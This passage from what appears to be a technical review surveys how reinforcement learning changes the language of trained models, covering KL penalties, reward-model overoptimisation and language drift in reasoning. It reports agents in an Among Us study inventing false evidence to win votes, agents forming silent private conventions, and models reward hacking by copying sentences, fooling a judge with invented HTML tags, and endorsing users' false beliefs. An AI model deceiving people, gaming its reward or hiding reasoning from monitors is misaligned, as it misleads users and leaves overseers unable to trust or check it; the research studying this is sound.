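Cicero also needed tens of thousands of human games, which most tasks do not have. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used no human games. In its version of Among Us, four crewmates and one imposter move around a grid of rooms. The crewmates carry out tasks while the imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, each surviving player speaks twice, in messages of up to 20 tokens, and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the imposter.

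A single language model, RWKV with 1.5 billion parameters, chooses both the moves and the words. Its basic loss combines the game's reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[\gamma^t r_t - \lambda_{\text{NL}}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid h_t)}\Big]$$

Here h is everything the player has seen and heard so far, a is the next token, r is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. The average of the log-ratio is a KL penalty with coefficient λ_NL.

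Winning or losing says little about any one message, so Sarkar and colleagues added two more signals. Between messages, the game asks every living crewmate whom they would vote for. The *listening loss* trains them to name the true imposter, q:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid h_t)$$

The *speaking reward* pays a crewmate for the change in what the crewmates believe after its message:

$$r^{\text{speak}}_t = B_t - B_{t'}, \qquad B_t = \sum_k \pi^k(q\mid h^k_t)$$

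B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter, and t′ is the time of the previous survey. If three crewmates each assign the imposter 30% before a message and 50% after it, the speaker's reward is 0.6.

With both additions, the crewmates won twice as often as with the basic loss. Most of the gain came from learning to listen rather than from the speaking reward. Crewmates trained with only the basic loss voted almost at random, even when they started from a model that could already identify imposters. The gain held when imposters and crewmates trained against each other over several rounds and the imposters learned to mislead, with the crewmates' win rate settling between 51% and 56%.

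### Four ways the talk went wrong

Sarkar and colleagues got these results only after dealing with several failures in the messages. When the penalty coefficient was too low, every model trained with reinforcement learning abandoned English within a few iterations. The agents wrote random tokens during discussions and stopped improving at the game, so the drift did not help them win. Tuning the coefficient carefully fixed the problem.

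Even with a strong enough penalty, crewmates that all learned at once sometimes began to send blank lines when it was their turn to speak. Only the imposter still spoke, so the crewmates voted it out. In other runs, everyone waited in the starting room and voted out the first player to leave. These conventions won nearly every game in the first round of training, although an imposter who knew about them could easily have defeated them. A KL penalty is a weak defence against silence because a blank line need not be improbable under a language model. The agents of Cohen and colleagues also fell silent under a KL limit.

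Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by freezing one crewmate, much as Lewis and colleagues had frozen the partner in two-player bargaining. The frozen crewmate keeps talking and does not adopt the others' voting rule, so a convention that depends on everyone's silence no longer works.

Game commands also leaked into conversation. Each legal move corresponds to a single token, and rewarding good moves made those tokens more likely everywhere, including in the middle of a discussion. The remedy was a loss for predicting the next observation o, which the game supplies as an English sentence:

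$$L_{\text{world}} = -\lambda_{\text{WM}}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log\pi(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, a_t)$$

This works like supervised replay, with the game's own descriptions in place of human text. It also influenced the style of the messages. Crewmates began to offer observations as evidence, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)", which other players could easily understand.

The agents invented some of that evidence. In one discussion about the death of Player Purple, a crewmate announced that Player Red had killed Player Blue, but Player Blue was alive and spoke next. Red really was the imposter, and the crewmates voted Red out.

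Sarkar and colleagues had no fix for this, and the speaking reward encourages it. A false clue that points to the right player earns as much as a true one if the others find it equally convincing. The KL penalty does little to discourage a false claim in ordinary English, and such a claim can still sway a frozen crewmate. Training on observations may make false reports more convincing. The speaker still votes for the player it accuses, so a reader could predict its vote from its messages while being misled about what happened in the game. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and name truthfulness as a goal for future work. A program could check such claims against the game's record of where everyone was, but few real conversations have such a record.

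The agents talked only to other agents, so the study can't show how well people would understand them. Many of the sample messages are grammatical but confused. For example, one player says that a dead body is the imposter.

### Terse messages and stock phrases

Later groups of language models have produced less gibberish, but their messages still change under training. In *Optima* (2024), Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a single Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to play both sides of a conversation. In one task, each agent held part of the information needed to answer a question. In another, one agent proposed an answer and the other criticised it. The reward combined the task score, a penalty for each token and a bonus for conversations to which the original model assigned high probability.

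Removing the likelihood bonus lowered the task score in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.5 points. Without it, the token penalty usually made the agents' messages even shorter, and they left out information their partner needed. When asked which of two films came out later, one agent sent only "1968" and a guess, without saying which film the year belonged to. With the bonus, it sent the film's title and year as a labelled list. The bonus made the messages easier to interpret but did not require prose, because a language model can also assign high probability to structured data.

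He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models on hidden-role games such as Werewolf, rewarding them for winning and penalising badly formatted moves. They also applied a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02. Its reference model had learned the games from other language models, so the penalty tied the agents to machine-written conversation. In their main set-up, one player learned while frozen copies of the reference model played as its teammates. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 57% to 81% on the training games and from 40% to 54% on new ones. Training the whole team together did as well on the training games but less well on the new ones.

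Frozen teammates are only a partial solution. In a repeat of the main run, the win rate on new games rose to 51% and then fell to 38%. He and colleagues also found that training for too long produced formulaic messages and rigid habits. Some of what the agents learned worked only against the opponent they had practised with. When they played the side that hides its identity, their win rate rose from 52% to 74% against that opponent but stayed at 37.5% against an unfamiliar model. Their skill at finding hidden players carried over much better.

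An agent's messages can also shrink when its partners are frozen. In Avalon, another hidden-role game, the Assassin can win at the end by identifying which player is Merlin. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained an Assassin among fixed models and rewarded it only for its side's victory. Its win rate rose, but its messages became shorter, often just brief agreement, because talking earned it almost nothing. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded agents for changing other players' votes, one model's messages grew much longer.

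They then trained all the players on one side together, with rewards for identifying hidden roles and influencing votes. The win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. Sarkar and colleagues' silent crewmates also won nearly every game, so a high win rate does not rule out a private convention. But human judges rated the trained agents' behaviour as more strategic and persuasive, which is evidence that people could still follow it.

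Swapping partners tests for a private code more directly. Turkcan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, trained small models to write hints that help others correct their answers to mathematics problems. The hint-writer earned a point when another agent's wrong answer became right and lost one when a right answer became wrong, averaged over the listeners. A KL penalty of 0.1 discouraged hints that the original model would be unlikely to write. The same trained weights wrote and read the hints, so a private code could develop. Turkcan then mixed agents of different sizes that had trained separately, and they answered 81% of problems correctly, compared with 72% for a simple majority vote. This suggests that other models could still understand the hints, but part of the gain comes from giving confident agents more weight in the vote, which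 doesn't require hints.

Reasoning models can also become harder for each other to understand without training together. Sullivan and Koller found this in models trained from the same starting point on the same task, with only the random seed changed. They conclude that a developer cannot count on one such model to understand, and therefore monitor, another's reasoning.

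## Dialogue models trained on human approval

Training a chatbot on human approval seems less likely to cause drift than training it to play a game, because people should give gibberish bad ratings, but they can't rate everything a training run produces. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, collected at most 60,000 human judgments for runs of two million samples. Developers therefore use a substitute, such as a count of how often users laugh, or a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of several texts a person would prefer. The chatbot can then learn to produce text that scores well on the substitute but that people would dislike, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

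### Learning from recorded conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots on people's reactions to earlier chatbots. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. The reward rose when users replied in a positive tone, typed more, talked for longer or wrote "ha". It also rose when the bot's reply was close in meaning to what the user had said. The bot could also raise the reward at any time by asking a question.

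The new bots learned only from these recordings. Their algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the total reward Q that would follow from each possible next word. The estimate for a word includes the highest estimate among the words that could follow it. The vocabulary had 20,000 words and most continuations never occurred in the recordings, so many of the estimates were guesses, and the highest guess is usually too high. A bot that learns from fixed recordings can't discover such mistakes by trying out replies on people during training, so it moves towards strange text whose value it has overestimated.

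The KL penalty enters this calculation as an adjustment to the reward for every word:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{k\ge t}\Big[\frac{r_k}{c} + \log p(a_k\mid s_k) - \log \pi(a_k\mid s_k)\Big]$$

Here p is the dialogue model before reinforcement learning, r is the reward and c corresponds to β. If the bot writes a word half of the time where p would write it 1% of the time, the penalty for that word is c log(0.5/0.01), or 3.9c. The word has to increase the reward by 3.9c to offset this penalty.

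A variant called Ψ-learning also changes the backward step. It replaces the value of the best next word with the logarithm of an average of exponentiated values, weighted by p. Suppose ordinary next words are worth 0, and the network wrongly gives a value of 5 to a word that has a one-in-a-million probability under p. Using the best value passes an error of 5 back to the earlier words, while the weighted version passes back only log(1 + 10⁻⁶ × e⁵), or about 0.00015.

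Ninety people chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Training | Quality | Fluency | Relevance to the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 1.91 |
| Sampling words from p and choosing the one with the highest Q | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| Q-learning, KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 2.38 |
| Ψ-learning, KL penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.31 |

Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and filled its limit of 30 tokens with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The penalty prevented most of this damage to the English, and the bot wrote plausible, rather cheerful lines such as "i'm glad to see you". Jaques and colleagues found that the penalised bots' total ratings were significantly higher, though a fluency score of 3.73 out of 7 is still poor. The bots trained with reinforcement learning drew more positive reactions from users than the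 original dialogue model did, but people did not rate their quality higher.

The method in the second row of the table resembles the reranking that worked well in the picture games, but it got the lowest ratings. Jaques and colleagues report that the network that chose the words had drifted so far from p that its estimates for ordinary language were unrealistic. The bot also chose one word at a time instead of choosing among finished sentences, so the limit that reranking sets on divergence is 30 times looser for a 30-word reply.

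### Gibberish, and a reversed sign

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for story continuations that a sentiment classifier rated as positive. Without the KL penalty, the model continued every story with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. When they added an entropy bonus, the model still wrote gibberish, with slightly more varied wording. The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for text that is likely under the original model, so the likelihood reward was the part that kept the text English.

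A programming accident showed that the penalty does not prevent a model from learning to produce text that people rate poorly. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because it would also reward the model for moving away from the reference model. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals evidently cancelled out for the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to natural language.

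The instructions told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only such text, even when the story began innocently. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to halt a run, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

The penalty for leaving human text worked as intended throughout that night. It keeps a model's output in English but doesn't determine which kind of human text the model imitates, so it didn't rule out sexually explicit stories, which people also write.

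The same study also produced fluent reward hacking without a bug. After training on 60,000 human judgments, a model that summarised news articles copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles, although they liked the article's first three sentences even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. It was a fairly good sign, since 29 of the 30 summaries the researchers checked were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human summaries. But the researchers had wanted a model that could summarise in its own words. Because the copied sentences were fluent, no measure of readability would have revealed the problem.

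### How much optimisation a reward model can take

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained larger models, with more careful rating, to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the KL penalty to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time.

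"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also reports what happens when policies are optimized more strongly against a reward model. Using an earlier reward model, the researchers trained a series of policies with different penalty coefficients and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved away from the starting model, people first liked the summaries more and then less. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

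One of these policies had moved 250 nats from its starting point in summaries of at most about 48 tokens, or more than 5 nats per token, compared with about 0.4 in Ziegler and colleagues' story continuations. It summarized a post about a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a misspelled complaint. Nearly the same complaint followed its summaries of posts about a landlord and a roommate. Yet Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post. Much of the meaning probably survived the broken grammar because the reward model had been trained on people's judgments of ordinary summaries and then frozen, so it could not adapt to a private code as a partner in a game can.

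Likelihood was also a poor guide to quality among already fluent texts. When people compared two summaries from the trained models, they preferred the one to which the supervised model assigned a higher probability at most half of the time. They preferred the one with the higher reward model score 62% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall more exactly. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled pairs of texts, smaller reward models learned from its labels, and policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. Taking distance as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, d = √KL, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

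$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. In these experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1). For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, a divergence of about 20 nats, where the gold score is 0.4 × 4.48 ≈ 1.79.

| KL divergence (nats) | 4 | 20 | 100 | 148 |
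|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.45 | 1.79 | 0.79 | 0 |

Two features of the curve hold for any positive values of a and b. The whole gain is gone at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence of the peak. And a policy that stops at a fifth of that divergence already has about 80% of the gain. If the curve is right, a developer who wants readable text can stop well before the peak without losing much quality. (The formula can't be exact very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.)

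Gao and colleagues then varied the coefficient of an explicit KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so runs with a penalty followed the same curve but stopped earlier on it. They compare the effect to early stopping. At a given distance, the penalty raised the score the policy was trained on but not the gold score. They caution that the result may be sensitive to other settings, and their training algorithm already limited how much the policy could change at each step. A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful, but the developer has to choose a coefficient instead of a stopping time, and both are hard to choose without a gold score.

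They also studied *best-of-n sampling*, a form of reranking in which the reward model picks one of n answers from the unchanged starting model. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 began "A tornado is usually a swirling cloud of swirling air". The small reward model scored the tornado answer above the sponge, 0.90 to 0.23, but the gold model scored it below, −0.34 to 0.48. Reranking can therefore select a readable but wrong answer even though the divergence from the starting model is only about 3.6 nats with 100 samples.

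These experiments used models now several generations old, but later methods have the same problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

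### Does the penalty still limit reward hacking?

The KL penalty remains standard where the reward comes from human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a typical part of such training, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes modern pipelines as optimising the same penalised objective. Many developers have dropped the penalty where a rule checks the answer, as in mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, though the makers of Kimi kept the penalty for stability.

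Recent tests disagree on whether the penalty works. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on scores from another language model, which judged answers without reasoning first. It compared training without a penalty to training with penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case, which fits Gao and colleagues' result.

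Ackermann and colleagues found a large benefit from a KL penalty. They trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, with a language model judge that could see the correct answer scoring each attempt. Without the penalty, the trained models used superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge. The share of problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after. With the penalty, it rose to 55.5%.

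The type of reward hacking may explain the disagreement. A reference model gives strings of needless brackets a very low probability, so they incur a high penalty. Reward hacking in ordinary prose incurs a much lower one. One example is sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has signalled. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher. At β = 0.5, the best policy under the KL penalty agrees with the mistake 65% of the time. This policy still writes normal English, and its divergence from the reference model is less than half a nat.

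### Alternatives to a fixed reference

Ackermann and colleagues compared the penalty with *gradient regularisation*. If J is the average reward and φ stands for the policy's parameters, training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises steep slopes, so training favours policies whose reward hardly changes when the parameters change a little. The idea is that reward hacks tend to be narrow peaks. For example, a judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with a particular arrangement of brackets, but not to similar answers. The term contains no reference model, so it doesn't hold the policy near its starting point.

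The table gives some of the results. The chat column shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred a model's answer to a reference answer.

| Training | Chat (3B model) | Mathematics, language-model judge (1.5B) | Mathematics, rule-based reward (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

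Gradient regularisation performed best in all three settings. The KL penalty helped when a language model or a reward model gave the score, but made little difference with the rule-based reward. With a smaller model, the penalty lowered accuracy under the rule-based reward from 52.1% to 44.2%, which helps explain why developers omit the penalty with rule-based rewards.

These are tests of reward hacking on small models, and none measured readability. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a wrong solution if its reward peak is broad. A terse private shorthand might be such a solution, since small changes to it need not affect the reward, and nothing else in the method favours English.

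They also tested *reference resets*, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference model with the current policy at intervals. On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed coefficient did as well. But resets can also weaken the tie to human text. Each round reweights the previous round's optimal policy by e^(R/β), so the optimum after i rounds is the same as for a single round with the coefficient β/i. In the negotiation with three messages, four rounds at β = 1 therefore lead to the optimum for β = 0.25, where the agent writes gibberish 99.7% of the time.

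Other researchers would rather correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but leaves the fault in place. One correction is to be pessimistic about text on which the reward is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward r for a text as a range of possible values and derive the pessimistic score

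$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose half the reward models in a group give the gibberish in the negotiation 10 points and the other half give it none. The average is 5, but at β = 1 the pessimistic score is only 0.69. A firm offer that every model scores at 7 still scores 7. With a very large β the formula gives the average, and with a β near zero it gives the lowest score in the group, both of which developers already used to combine reward models. The formula can't help when all the models share a mistake, as they might if they had all learned from raters who liked copied sentences.

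*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a corrected reward, called CALIF, for training models to obey instructions that a program can check. GPT-5.6 Sol compared answers from models trained with CALIF and with the standard method, and CALIF won 78.1% of the time, counting ties as half. CALIF also reduced reward hacking in a separate run without a KL penalty. However, that run still compared the policy's text with a model from before the training, because CALIF calibrates its reward with a frozen reference model that has to process every answer.

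## Reasoning models trained with and without a language constraint

A reward model scores the whole text of a chatbot's answer, so gibberish can lower the score. RLVR scores only the final answer, so it doesn't penalise gibberish in the chain of thought. Several developers also dropped the KL penalty, which left nothing in the training objective that favoured readable reasoning.

### Dropping the KL penalty and bringing it back

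*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a much-cited argument for dropping the penalty. The recipe builds on GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and credits each answer i according to how far its reward lies above the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each successful attempt gets a credit of 1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives the same credit, including any garbled ones.

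The DAPO team accepts that a KL penalty makes sense in training on human approval, where developers want to adjust a model's behaviour without changing it much. But a model that learns to write long chains of thought moves far from its starting point anyway, so the team considers the restriction unnecessary. This is a reason to expect a strong penalty to hinder training, but it doesn't address how the model's writing might change. The results also don't isolate the effect of the penalty. DAPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO, but the breakdown of this gain covers only the recipe's other changes.

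The DAPO team often saw gibberish in very long answers. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. DAPO gives every token the same weight, which discourages gibberish in long answers more strongly when the answer is wrong but also reinforces it more strongly when the answer is right. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for even longer chains of thought, adopts this weighting and also drops the KL penalty.

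NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes a prolonged training method called ProRL, argues instead for keeping the penalty. It says the case for dropping it applies mostly to base models, which have learned only to predict text. ProRL started from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that already wrote coherent chains of thought, so there was reason to keep the trained model close to it. Without a penalty, the model's entropy also fell sharply early in training. GRPO learns by comparing different answers to the same question, so it learns little from a model that always gives nearly the same answer.

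As training continued, the model diverged further from the original until the divergence penalty dominated the objective and the updates shrank. When the researchers extended their first run, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. They therefore began resetting the reference model, restarting the optimiser each time, and progress resumed.

ProRL's penalty coefficient was only 0.0001. If a right answer is worth one point, the penalty cancels that point only when the divergence reaches 10,000 nats, which is more than one nat per token in an 8,000-token answer. A penalty this weak may stabilize training, but it can't do much to keep the prose readable. In the third of the eight runs, the model began to repeat its answers without finishing them, and the researchers had to add a separate penalty for answers that did not end properly.

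Ackermann and colleagues tested whether gradually lowering β would work as well as resetting the reference model when training on human preferences. They chose the schedule so that both methods had the same theoretical optimum in each round. Lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as resetting. They attribute the difference to the reset penalty, which keeps the policy near the good answers it has just found. Resetting is a sensible way to gain reward, but it anchors the model to its own recent successes rather than to human text.

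Open recipes from 2026 still differ in whether and how they use a KL penalty. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries with a penalty coefficient of 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removes it after 80. In a run without the penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy then levelled off. For their social-game agents, He and colleagues kept a penalty of 0.02 throughout training, while other researchers still use DAPO without one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover ProRL, finds that most methods include a KL term. These examples are too few to establish what most developers do in 2026.

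Both ProRL and ReToolSQL keep the penalty largely for the sake of exploration, which is a different goal from readability.

### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, wrote chains of thought that were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, added a language-consistency reward to the reward for a correct answer:

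$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

A chain of thought with 170 English words and 30 Chinese ones earns 0.85 when the target language is English.

For an ablation in the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a reward for language consistency. Consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on mathematics and slightly worse on programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable output.

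This anchor is much cruder than a KL penalty. A list of English words in random order earns the full reward, and so does a fluent derivation in which a word has changed its meaning. The anchor prevents only one visible kind of drift, switching between languages, and that is not always a fault. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

The pressure to leave the target language is much stronger when the model reasons less well in it. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the question. Without the language reward, accuracy rose, and the model responded to every question in English.

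### Cross-lingual collapse

To study this switch, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, translated GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, and trained several models on the translations with GRPO. A program removed the mathematical notation and then measured the share of words in each language's script. The table gives some results on the translated test problems.

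| Model | Language | Accuracy, before → after | Words in that language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Korean | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 97.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Chinese | 49.7% → 83.3% | 81.2% → 0.3% |
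| Llama 3.1, 8B | Chinese | 83.0% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 90.8% |

Before training, the smaller Llama model solved 53.8% of the problems in Ukrainian and 80.2% of the same problems in English. When it occasionally reasoned in English, it was therefore more likely to reach the right answer, and GRPO reinforced the English reasoning. Between steps 100 and 250, English replaced Ukrainian almost completely and accuracy rose sharply.

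The OLMo model's extra accuracy came from learning to apply its English reasoning to Chinese questions. Before training, it solved 35.8% of the problems only when they were posed in English, and training in Chinese cut that share to 9.9%. Of the problems the trained model solved in Chinese, it also solved 95.7% when they were posed in English.

Park and colleagues conclude that a model abandons a language faster when its training data contained less of it. The smaller Llama model fits this pattern, but Qwen kept its Ukrainian, and OLMo gave up Chinese even though Chinese is not a rare language. The collapses in the table came with the largest accuracy gains, as expected if switching to English produced them. Larger models could still collapse, while HyperCLOVA X, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for Korean, still wrote 98.2% of its words in Korean after training.

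Someone who reads English may find a collapsed model as easy to follow as before, or easier, but the person who asked the question in Ukrainian will find it harder. The reward for correct answers did not push these models towards a private code, because they could already reason well in a public language.

Park and colleagues tried three remedies on the smaller Llama model in Ukrainian. One added half the share of Ukrainian words to the reward for a correct answer, as in DeepSeek's method. Another added a fixed bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words were Ukrainian and the answer had more than ten words, so that the model could not get the bonus with a very short reply. The third left the reward unchanged but discarded any attempt that was at least half English and sampled another.

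| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Reward for the share of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Bonus for mostly Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Filtering out English attempts | 63.8% | 88.0% |

With the first remedy, an answer entirely in Ukrainian earns half a point more than one entirely in English. English answers would have to be right 50 percentage points more often to make up for this, and before training they were right only about 26 points more often. The remedies therefore worked, but they lost 42% to 51% of the 17-point gain in accuracy. Park and colleagues elsewhere give the loss as up to about 30%, which is too low for this experiment. Filtering was the best of the three on both measures, except that the bonus produced a slightly lower share of English words.

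These figures measure how much performance a model loses when it is made to reason in its weaker language. They shouldn't be used to estimate the loss from keeping an English-speaking model's English clear. DeepSeek's ablation, which found a slight loss in programming, is closer evidence for that.

Training on harder problems made collapse more likely. Qwen trained on the Korean version of GSM8K for 1,000 steps still wrote 94% of its words in Korean on GSM8K and 88% on MATH500, a harder test. When Park and colleagues added more difficult problems to the training, the Korean share on MATH500 fell to 69% after 1,000 steps and 2.1% after 2,000, by which point the share on GSM8K was 14.5%. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 46.7%, compared with about 26% for the model trained only on GSM8K. The longer training accounts for some of the difference between the two models, but the Korean share on MATH500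 had already fallen to 69% after the same number of steps. Supervised training on Korean solutions to the same mix of problems kept the output 94.5% Korean but reached only 30.9% accuracy.

Park and colleagues describe the collapse as largely irreversible, but their evidence is weak. They took a Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it further with GRPO on Korean problems, and its share of Korean fell steeply. This repeats the kind of training that causes collapse, so the failure to recover is not surprising. A fairer test would train a collapsed model on Korean solutions or add a strong language reward. DeepSeek's ablation suggests that such a reward can at least stop a decline.

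### Three small models and their readers

A chain of thought can stay in English and still be unclear. Alongside their theorems on drift, Sullivan and Koller tested whether other models could follow a model's chain of thought. They trained three base models on GSM8K in English: Llama 3.2 (about 1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (about 1 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion). They trained each model using RLVR with DAPO and, separately, using supervised training on written solutions, with five random seeds per combination, for a total of 30 runs.

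The readability test used fragments of each chain of thought, cut at ten points from the very beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models read each fragment without the question and guessed the trained model's answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. The readability scores below summarise the gap between the two kinds of training over all ten points. A negative score means the readers guessed less accurately from the RLVR model's reasoning.

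| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Readability to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, with accuracy matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Readability to separately trained copies | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, with accuracy matched | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

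Sullivan and Koller do not explain the units of these scores, so the scores are safest to use only for comparing the models. Matching accuracy means taking the run with the higher final score and choosing an earlier version that was about as accurate as the other run's best. This barely changed the results, so the difference in readability does not come simply from one method producing models that are better at math.

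Only Llama's and Gemma's reasoning became harder to read, which the paper attributes to how new the task was to them. After answering a question, base models go on to invent and answer another, and the scoring program took the last answer it found. When first answers were counted as well, Qwen solved about 61% of the problems before training, Llama about 8% and Gemma 3%. Much of Qwen's improvement therefore came from learning to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour.

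The examples give some idea of what changed. One problem asks what a dog's grooming costs if the normal price is $100 and a new customer gets 30% off. The Llama model trained with RLVR calls the $100 "the cost of the dog", takes off $30 and correctly answers $70. The sentences are grammatical, but a reader would think that someone had bought a dog for $100. Another problem asks how many friends Lily and Amy have in total if Lily has 50 and Amy has 20 more than Lily. Gemma correctly works out that Amy has 70, but then states that Lily has 100 and adds 20 to reach 120, the correct total. The reward covered only the answer, so the response earned full credit despite the false step.

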